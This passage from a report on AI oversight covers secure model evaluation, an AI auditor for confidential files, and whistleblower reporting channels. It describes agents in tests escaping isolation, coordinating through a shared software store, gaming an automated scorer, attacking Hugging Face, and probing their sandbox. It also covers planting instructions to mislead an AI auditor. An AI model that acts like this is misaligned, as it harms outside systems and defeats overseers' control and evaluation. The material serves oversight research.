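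3. **Attestation.** The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected. The signed report also includes a number that the checker has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. **Loading the secrets.** The developer now sends in the weights and the regulator sends in its questions, each over an encrypted connection.
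5. **The query.** The environment puts the questions to the model, but only after both sides have approved the code that does so.
6. **The answer.** The environment releases the agreed result, such as the percentage of dangerous requests the model fulfilled, to one side or both.
7. **Deletion.** The environment shuts down and destroys the temporary key, so any data left behind is unreadable.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A program that secretly emailed the weights to a competitor would still produce a valid attestation. Each side therefore has to read the code, or trust someone who has, and confirm that this code produces the hash in the attestation report. If part of the code is a trade secret, its owner can hide that part while a tool checks that it uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

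### Trials with real models

The first trial across two organisations took place in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic and the UK institute worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

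Google DeepMind carried out the first trial with real secrets and announced it in August 2026. The company's account is *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from an industry safety benchmark, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of the model for harmful content, using its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

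The technical report gives no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety. Trask and colleagues also admit several weaknesses. Google could not rewrite all its private code to use only open-source functions, so AVERI had to accept some code that no outsider had inspected. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

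The last weakness matters most for a regulator. People usually argue that these environments are trustworthy because cheating would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to conspire. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. That was reasonable because AVERI and Google were cooperating, but a regulator investigating a company it distrusts should insist on someone else's servers and an independent check of the attestation.

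Model size is another obstacle. The trial used a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 1,000-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that trusted execution environments suit limited checks on a single chip until the technology works reliably across whole clusters. Today, a regulator can therefore more easily use such an environment to examine a small model or a folder of documents than to test the largest models.

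### Agentic Witnessing

A whistleblower's case often depends on documents, since the question may be whether managers saw a test result before they released a model. Answering that takes some judgement about what the documents mean. A human inspector has that judgement but can't forget what she reads, whereas an AI auditor's memory can be wiped, as Baker and colleagues point out.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes and tests such an auditor. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The system has three parties:

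- The **prover** owns the files and keeps them on its own machines. In a safety investigation, this would be the AI company.
- The **verifier** wants to know something about the files but may not see them. This would be the regulator.
- The **auditor** is an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment. It reads the files for the verifier, and its code is public so that both sides can inspect it.

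The company first issues a signed ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions and 50 requests for data per question. It also gives the auditor a list of all the files with a hash of each. If a file's hash later doesn't match the list, the auditor stops the audit, so the company can't rewrite a document after hearing the questions.

The regulator uses its own AI agent to break a broad question into narrow ones. The auditor searches and reads the files, then replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output, and the regulator gets no explanation. The company and the auditor both sign a running record of their exchange. At the end, the company receives a full log, including the questions and the auditor's reasoning, which it could show to a court. The regulator receives an encrypted copy, which it can read only with the company's help.

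#### The tests

Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The verifier had to answer five broad questions about each. Two depended on the paper: whether the code implemented it, and whether there was good evidence that the published results came from the code. The other three were about the code's quality. Rowstron then repeated each audit with a wrong paper, chosen at random from the same set.

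| Question | With the correct paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the results came from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Is the code complete, is it of production quality, and is its cryptography correct? | 63 answers in all | 18 of the 63 answers changed |

With the correct papers, each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions. Rowstron inspected the five unexpected answers in the first two rows and judged them correct. In one case, the source files were little more than empty skeletons.

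The last row is less encouraging, because 29 per cent of the answers about quality changed even though the code was the same both times. A regulator should therefore ask whether a report gives a success rate above 30 per cent rather than whether the company took safety seriously.

As a further check, Rowstron gave a Google coding tool full access to the code and the papers. The tool agreed with all of the auditor's answers about whether the code matched the correct paper and disputed 11 of the answers about quality. But the auditor also ran on one of Google's Gemini models, so the two may make the same mistakes.

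The most relevant result for AI safety came when Rowstron audited his own project. An early draft of the paper described a limit on the number of questions, and the system correctly reported that the code contained no such limit at the time. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a company has built a safeguard that it promised in its safety framework.

The prototype did not protect any secrets. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he simulated the trusted execution environment. The auditor also sent file contents to a Gemini model outside that environment. A small model running inside it would keep everything private but reason less well.

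A company could also plant an instruction in a file telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron sees no way to prevent this, but the planted text would remain in the signed log as proof of cheating. The regulator can ask the auditor whether the files contain such instructions, but it would probably need a court or a statute to make the company open the log and show the proof.

### How much the answers can reveal

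A dishonest regulator, or a spy working for one, could try to extract secrets through the questions. Rowstron bounds the information that can leak by multiplying the number of questions by the most information one answer can carry, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. If each question has four possible answers, each answer carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits.

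If the auditor can answer only yes or no, each answer reveals at most 1 bit, so a session of 200 answers reveals at most 200 bits. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At that rate, a thief would need 40 billion sessions to extract it, or more than 1,200 years at one session a second. The actual leak is usually smaller, because the regulator learns little from an answer it could have predicted.

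But 200 bits are enough for many other secrets, such as a 128-bit encryption key. The thief would only have to ask whether each bit of the key is a one. Rowstron's limit of 80 bits would keep the whole key from leaking in one session but not in two, so the company has to limit the total over all sessions. In 7 of the 21 audits with the correct papers, the verifier asked more than 40 questions altogether. In the longest audit, it asked 54, which raises the bound to 108 bits.

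A research idea fits too. "Train on the hardest problems first" has 35 characters, counting spaces, and takes 175 bits at 5 bits per character. A competitor who already had a list of 1,000 plausible methods would need ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the right one, because each answer can halve the list.

A cap on questions therefore protects model weights extremely well but barely protects algorithmic secrets. To protect those secrets, the two sides have to restrict the subjects of the questions, for instance to tests, dates and decisions. Rowstron suggests that the company could approve each question before the auditor answers it. This would protect training methods, but it would also let the company refuse any question that might embarrass it. An independent official could settle disputes over particular questions.

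The bound also counts only the answers, but delays can reveal information if the auditor takes longer over some files than others. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not implement this. A session of 40 questions would then last more than 13 hours, which is slow but acceptable for an investigation.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose the invented company with the 30 per cent limit on novices' success gives the regulator a hash of the 100 grading sheets on the day of the test. If only 25 novices succeeded, the company could later prove that the hashed sheets record no more than 30 successes, without showing anyone the sheets. The regulator would not have to trust a chip manufacturer or an AI auditor.

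This works because counting is an exact computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) mentions existing systems that check computations on private models and training data, and others that certify the fairness of decisions. But someone first had to judge whether each novice had succeeded, and the paper proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for every check that depends on an outside judgement or experiment. In its example, a buyer who wants to repeat the laboratory test on a secret drug molecule needs a sample, which reveals the secret.

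They also prove that the problem disappears if the outside judge digitally signs each answer. In the invented case, an independent biologist would grade the novices' work and sign each grade, and the company could then prove how many signed grades were passes. The biologist would still see the sensitive material, and everyone would have to trust her to grade honestly, but any number of regulators could check the result without seeing the material.

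The company has to produce the proof, and a company that failed its own test has no reason to volunteer one. Regulators could address this by requiring a proof for every test and inspecting any company that cannot supply one.

### What regulators can do now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model under *Article 92* of the AI Act, either to check compliance when the office has too little information or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

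Those rules let the Commission demand whatever access suits the purpose of the evaluation. This may include the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of the inspectors' activity, which helps keep the test questions secret from the company.

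The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must assess their independence, taking into account any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows a breach. The rules do not require a trusted execution environment, but the Commission sets the technical conditions of access and could use one.

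American arrangements, including the 30-day review in the executive order of June 2026, are voluntary. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for that review. Pillsbury also says the government's access comes with protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider threats. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that officials will use a classified process to measure the models' hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. Employees at AI companies therefore can't look up what officials will examine or how they will protect it.

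The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, was already testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank. But CAISI needs the developers' consent to test their models. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that month, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the administration had no authority to require such testing.

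The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also relies on agreements with companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The two had worked together before, so past cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model.

### Where an inspection can fail

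#### The company supplies the wrong evidence

All these methods examine only what the company provides. A trusted execution environment can prove that a test ran on a particular file, but that file might contain a safer model than the one customers or staff use. If the company has to register a hash of each model on the day it starts using it, a regulator can later check that the file it is testing matches the hash. The company could still register a harmless model and run a different one.

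Missing records are harder to detect than altered ones. Rowstron's auditor notices if a file changes during the audit, but not if someone left the failed test out of the folder beforehand. Researchers are looking for ways to prove that a company has declared everything its computers do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the data entering and leaving a computing cluster, so that an inspector can later look for undeclared work. The device is only a schematic design, and even a finished version would not reveal that a memo was missing from the files.

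#### An employee cannot start the inspection

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, nothing runs until both organisations approve. An engineer who is worried about a model usually has no authority to give her company's approval, and she cannot load the model's weights into an outside environment without breaking company rules, so she needs a regulator that can demand access.

#### Attackers break the hardware or software

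Attestation depends on secrets inside the chip. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to observe a server's memory traffic and extract the keys that Intel and AMD machines use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a trusted execution environment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a company under investigation has if the test runs in its own building.

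Ordinary software mistakes can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a system that uses such an environment to keep AI processing private. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had computed the hash of its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run different code while the attestation still looked correct.

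A regulator can reduce both risks by having outsiders audit the software and by putting the server in a room that both sides guard, so the locks and witnesses used in the simplest method are still useful in the most sophisticated one.

#### The regulator becomes a target

If the EU's inspectors copied the weights from several companies, their office would hold a more valuable collection than any single developer does, so they should leave the weights where they are whenever the test allows it. Even then, a regulator has its own secrets to protect, including dangerous test questions and perhaps the names of people who reported a company.

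UK AISI has found that a model under test can be a security risk to the tester. In one experiment, it let an AI agent explore its isolated environment. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out the operator's full name, and mapped part of the computer systems. In July 2026 the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during four days of cybersecurity tests that involved real outside systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). The institute has since tightened the security of its tests, and wrote in October that work remained.

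### How a tip can direct an inspection

An inspector who arrives without a lead may face thousands of files and a limit of 40 questions. An employee can tell her where to look. Suppose the employee at the invented company sends the regulator this message: "Look for version 3 of the novice test report from March. It gives a success rate of 41 per cent, and senior managers had it nine days before the release." The message contains no hazardous details or training methods.

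The regulator could then put three questions to an auditor like Rowstron's:

1. Do the files include version 3 of a report on a novice test from March?
2. Does that report give a success rate above 30 per cent with the model's help?
3. Did a senior manager receive it before the release date?

The answers reveal at most 6 bits. If all three are "true", the regulator has good grounds to demand the report or to read it in a guarded room. If the first is "false", the employee may have been mistaken, or someone may have removed the report. The regulator can then ask for the system's deletion records. Less precise tips also help. If an employee remembers only the month, the regulator can ask for every test that finished that month.

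Because the employee has copied nothing, the company can't accuse her of taking documents, and a limit on outbound data doesn't affect her. She still needs a safe way to reach the regulator, and she has disclosed confidential facts, though far fewer than a copy of the report would contain.

She could add the report's hash if the company's document system displays it. A common type of hash is 64 characters long, short enough to write on paper. Nobody can reconstruct a long report from its hash, but the regulator can use it to tell whether the company later hands over an edited version. The hash of a very short file is less safe, because someone could guess the contents and check whether the guess produces the same hash.

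The inspection may expose the employee who reported the danger. In Rowstron's system, the company receives a log of every question, so it may infer from a question about version 3 that someone who had seen that version talked. The regulator can hide the lead by asking about every test from that quarter and using the other 37 questions for routine matters. In Europe, it can also ask for the whole folder and have the company switch off the logs that would show which file its inspectors opened.

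Whether an employee's tip leads to an inspection of the model depends on where she sends it. The EU's AI Office can follow up with a compulsory evaluation if the model falls within its powers. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute can only ask the company for access, which it may refuse.

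## Reporting channels and the reporter's anonymity

People who notice a problem at work usually raise it internally before going to a regulator. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation. An employee of an AI company may not be sure that she has seen a problem. Before an investigation begins, she may speak to an expert, a lawyer, her employer and an authority, and each may learn something about the company's secrets and about her.

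### Asking an expert and a lawyer

Suppose an employee of the invented company has read the report in which 41 per cent of novices succeeded with the model's help. She isn't sure how serious the result is, but she can't describe it to a friend at a university because the figures are confidential. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

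The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) offers a service called Third Opinion for people in her position. Ganz and Koch describe it as a secure platform where employees can put anonymous questions to jointly selected independent experts. The employee leaves out anything confidential, so she might ask how many novices a test needs before a result above a company's limit is unlikely to be luck. The expert sees this question but not her name or the report. The expert could tell her that a test with 100 people deserves attention, but couldn't judge whether the company chose a sensible laboratory task without seeing the task. Ganz and Koch give no figures on how many people have used the service or what happened to their concerns.

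Employees can tell a lawyer more, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and federal trade-secret immunity covers a client who suspects a violation of law. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) advises insiders to consult a lawyer before they contact even an official channel. AIWI offers to connect them, anonymously if they wish, with lawyers who work for free, and to supply the technical expertise most lawyers lack.

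A lawyer can also submit the report for an employee, and officials can then ask the lawyer follow-up questions without learning the employee's name. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform.

### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

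An OpenAI employee can take a concern to her manager, the compliance team, or the Integrity Line, which the compliance team runs and which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it shares her report only with the few people who need it. The compliance team can ask her questions through the line. She may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, whereas whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that employees needed the company's consent.

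What happens next depends on how the compliance team classifies the report. If it alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews those involved, and normally sends an update within 30 days. If it raises an "AI safety concern", the team discusses it with subject experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation. The main text of the policy sets no deadline and requires no check for conflicts of interest, although the experts may have worked on the model the report is about.

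The review also covers only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision is safe. The two employees who complained about poor monitoring had already reached top executives, so a compliance officer could have closed the case after finding that the right people had made the decision.

OpenAI classes breaking a law or intentionally breaking the company's safety policy as misconduct, so an employee who shows that someone did either might get a proper investigation. But OpenAI also lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. The compliance team could therefore treat the same complaint as either misconduct or a safety concern.

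California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

#### What other companies publish

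When AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, OpenAI was the only one of six major companies that had done so. Anthropic published its policy around the end of that year. AIWI noted that Anthropic considers internal reports of non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. For staff in California, it may be SB 53. Employees elsewhere might have only the company's promise to protect them.

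Other developers disclose less:

- xAI answered the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by saying that it had a policy but did not publish it.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing.
- Alibaba had no public whistleblowing policy that the institute could find. Its code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).
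- Microsoft lets staff use its ordinary channels for concerns about its AI safety framework, with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.
- Alphabet and Meta did not reply when the news site Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He did not name the company, because he was still trying to work with it.

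Companies publish even less about how their reporting channels are used than about their policies. As of July 2025, no major AI company published how many reports it had received or what became of them, and by that December OpenAI had not committed to doing so. Anthropic told METR that nobody had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage risks, but that could mean either that staff had seen nothing wrong or that they didn't trust the channel. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so these remarks don't show how common such distrust is.

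### Reporting to an authority

The EU's AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025, and AIWI calls it the first official channel in the world that specialises in AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report violations of the AI Act. A report goes through these steps:

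1. The employee writes in any official EU language and can attach documents. She need not give her name.
2. Three dedicated staff members receive the report. They need her consent before they share anything that identifies her with a third party.
3. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case.
4. Officials ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which she can answer without identifying herself.
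5. The office tells her what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The deadlines come from *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). An employee in California can also use the tool, but European law would not normally protect her from retaliation, so she would rely mainly on the office keeping her identity secret. AIWI thinks the design looks strong, though it helped draft the channel's policies and admits it can't verify how the protections work in practice. The Commission's page gives no figures on reports received or investigations opened.

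The European Commission's similarly named *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which takes complaints about AI systems from the public, is much less private because it requires a name and contact details. An employee who used it by mistake could identify herself unnecessarily.

The companies' policies point to no comparable specialised tool in California. OpenAI refers staff to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline for breaches of SB 53 and for potentially catastrophic safety issues. The Attorney General's annual reports on such warnings start only in 2027, so California has no official figures yet.

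### How a quotation can identify its source

All these channels can hide an employee's name, but her message may still reveal who she is. Suppose 40 of the invented company's 3,000 staff had permission to open the test report, and the access records show that six did. If the regulator then quotes a sentence from the report in a letter to the company, the company could narrow its search to those six.

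| What the company learns | People who fit | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone complained about safety tests | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The complaint quotes the report, and 40 people had permission to open it | 40 | 2.5% |
| Only six of the 40 opened it | 6 | 17% |
| The complaint also mentions a meeting that two of the six attended | 2 | 50% |

The quotation cuts the pool by a factor of 500. Encrypting the message makes no difference, because the company compares the quotation with its own records.

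Access records are also weak proof of who complained. One of the six may have described the report to a colleague who then complained, in which case none of the six is the source. Even if one of them is, the other five did not complain, and a manager looking for someone to blame will probably suspect whoever argued most about safety.

A company needs these records to investigate theft, so it can't stop keeping them. It could forbid anyone to search them to find out who wrote a protected report, and require an independent investigator to approve any search that might reveal the writer. Sharing safety findings more widely would also help protect the reporter's anonymity, because more people could have been the source.

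The recipient of a complaint also has to protect the reporter's identity. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises not to give anyone beyond authorised personnel information that could reveal the reporter's identity, even indirectly, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. A quotation from an internal report that six people opened is such information. If a compliance officer forwards it to the manager it criticises, the manager can narrow the search to those six people. The officials who investigate need to see the quotation because it makes the complaint credible, but the company's managers should not see it.

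### Routine interviews

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verifying a treaty hide whistleblowers among coworkers who have nothing to report. A company would regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors secure. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company could not tell from the length of a visit who had reported something. The company also could not block or alter what an employee said in person. A national regulator with the necessary powers could use the same method.

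The inspectors and the company would agree on the questions beforehand. An employee could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say what to investigate, but could not hand over weights, data or code. If an inspector pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell the company afterwards.

Interviewing everyone at the invented company would be affordable. If all 3,000 employees attended a half-hour interview twice a year, with half an hour of travel each time, that would take 6,000 hours of staff time. The time would be worth about $1.7 million at $557,000 for a 2,000-hour year, the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers. With two interviewers in each room, the regulator would also spend 6,000 hours, or three full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to write up notes.

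The interviews would probably be a heavier burden for the regulator. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office's safety unit has just over 40 people. Interviewing the staff of six such companies would take 18 of them. Baker and colleagues recognise that the method becomes impractical at companies like the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, and suggest sending mainly the most relevant staff to interviews. If the invented company sent only the 40 people with access to the report, staff time would fall to 80 hours a year, but the whistleblower would have only 39 others to hide among.

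If interviews took place twice a year, an employee would wait three months on average to report something she had just discovered, so she would need another channel for emergencies. If the regulator quoted her afterwards, the company could still narrow the search for the source to six people.

### Random inspections

An inspection can expose a reporter even if nobody quotes her. If inspectors arrive a week after six people read an alarming report, the company may guess that one of them complained. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes choosing inspection targets partly at random, so that a company can't tell whether a report prompted the visit.

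One way to measure the employee's protection is to compare two situations that differ only in whether she filed one report. The regulator chooses a number, δ, and designs its procedure so that the probability of any outcome, such as an inspection of her company this year, differs by at most δ between the two. If δ is 0.1, watching the inspections improves the company's chance of guessing correctly whether she filed the report by at most 5 percentage points, whatever it suspected beforehand. The protection weakens with each report she files, and after three the limit rises to 15 points.

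The simplest procedure is to pick a company at random most of the time and otherwise pick the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this is hardly better than ignoring the reports. With ten companies, a purely random choice misses the most-reported one 90 per cent of the time, and the mixed procedure with a δ of 0.1 still misses it at least 80 per cent of the time.

Their alternative counts the reports about each company, adds random noise to the counts, and sends inspectors to the company with the highest result. After an inspection, that company's count resets to zero. The noise needs to grow only very slowly as the number of planned inspections rises, so a company with far more reports than the others will almost certainly be inspected. In simulations, this method worked substantially better than the simple mixture.

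But under Richter and Kusner's guarantee, a single report can raise the chance of an inspection by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and one tester discovers that a model can help make a pathogen, her warning adds at most 10 percentage points to that chance. The method therefore suits problems that many employees report, but a regulator that receives one credible warning of a catastrophe should act on it directly. Since there are only a handful of leading developers, it could inspect all of them often and follow up her warning during the next routine visit. It would still have to choose its questions carefully to avoid exposing her, because the guarantee covers only the choice of whom to inspect.

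### What 30 earlier cases suggest

Beri and Baker's study of 30 famous whistleblowers offers some evidence on how they use reporting channels. Beri and Baker sampled the cases from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

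Many of the results are ranges because some facts are unknown. For example, the retaliation figure of 57 to 67 per cent reflects 17 clear cases and three uncertain ones. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats.

Only four people, or 13 per cent, are known to have sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who sent an intelligence report to The Intercept. The low figure is probably weak evidence of how often whistleblowers in general seek anonymity. Journalists can write a much fuller story about someone they can name, so people who stayed anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous cases. The same bias may inflate the retaliation figure, since a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy and an employer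 can't easily punish someone it can't identify.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker note that another study, which did not select whistleblowers for their fame, found the same shift towards outsiders, so this result is more reliable than the one on anonymity. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the press. If a company handles internal reports badly, some of them are therefore likely to reach the press.

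The study also suggests why people hesitate. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 per cent of the sample, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their report. Employees who stayed silent may have had stronger doubts.

### What the receiving agency needs

An agency can reduce the second doubt by investigating competently and showing that it does. Ganz and Koch recommend that it have technical AI experts, accept anonymous reports, meet fixed deadlines, and publish anonymised figures on the cases it receives, their outcomes and how long they take.

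The number of staff matters as well as their expertise. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort them. That is 500 to 830 tips per employee, or two to three every working day. An AI agency would probably receive far fewer, but an official might need days to understand one report about a training method. The AI Office is better prepared than most agencies because most of its safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but they also have other work, such as evaluating models.

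The agency has to store reports in a way that protects both the reporter and the public. A single file might contain an employee's name, a company's training method and part of a hazardous transcript, and few officials need all three. The agency could store them separately, so that a biologist who assesses the transcript never learns who sent it, and the official who writes to the reporter never sees the transcript.

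Deadlines like the EU AI Office's three months are reasonable for a complaint about paperwork but much too long when a company plans to release a dangerous model within days. An agency needs someone on duty who can read an urgent report within hours and reach an official with the power to act. The AI Office has such officials, but California's Attorney General might be unable to stop a release that broke no law.

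## Sharing with outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

An employee has less reason to take a warning outside her company if the company has agreed to show the evidence to an independent expert. Outside evaluators such as METR test models and investigate incidents under such agreements. But the staff who answer an evaluator's questions need to know what they may say. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, people publicly disputed whether its rules had been clear and whether the researchers had broken them.

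### How authorised sharing works

The company and the evaluator first agree on terms, usually in a contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out many of the terms that METR and OpenAI agreed to on 29 July for the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

| Term | What it settles | METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the evaluator may pursue | Seven questions about the AI agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July |
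| People | Who may enter, and who answers for the company | Three investigators, a technical contact at OpenAI, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Material | What the company provides | Records that OpenAI assembled, with no direct access to its systems |
| Publication | What the evaluator may tell others | METR could describe its scope and terms, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
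| Payment | Who bears the cost | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

Under terms like these, staff can share a lot without leaking anything. The nine researchers told METR how they understood the incident and how OpenAI had compiled the records. METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the public then learned what the agents had done without any employee having to copy a file or call a journalist.

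An outside evaluator can make a leak unnecessary only on subjects it is allowed to examine. Two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, and the public learned of their emails from a newspaper. This inquiry would have helped them little, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

Approval is the hardest term to write well, because a conversation can move beyond the approved topics before anyone can update the agreement. Suppose the invented company whose model raised novices' success rate to 41 per cent invites an evaluator to check that test, and names the tester as its contact. The evaluator asks how the graders counted partial successes, and answering is plainly her job. He then asks why this model did so much better than the last one, and she replies that the company trained it on a new kind of laboratory data. He may need this to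 judge whether the next model will be more dangerous, but she has disclosed an algorithmic secret. Answering was her duty if the agreement covers the causes of the result, but it may have been misconduct if the agreement, which she may never have seen, covers only the scoring.

A company could remove most of this doubt by giving each contact a one-page list of what she may discuss freely, what needs approval, who can approve it, and which messaging system to use. The approver would need to reply within hours, since staff will bypass one who takes a week. A record of each item shared would protect the company against leaks and the employee against a later accusation.

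### The Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The model that did most of this was an internal prototype OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

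Later that month METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* identifies the central questions as which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. OpenAI agreed to an inquiry into the agents' reasoning but not into how training had shaped it. It also added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

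METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI models under control. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

#### What the investigators needed to see

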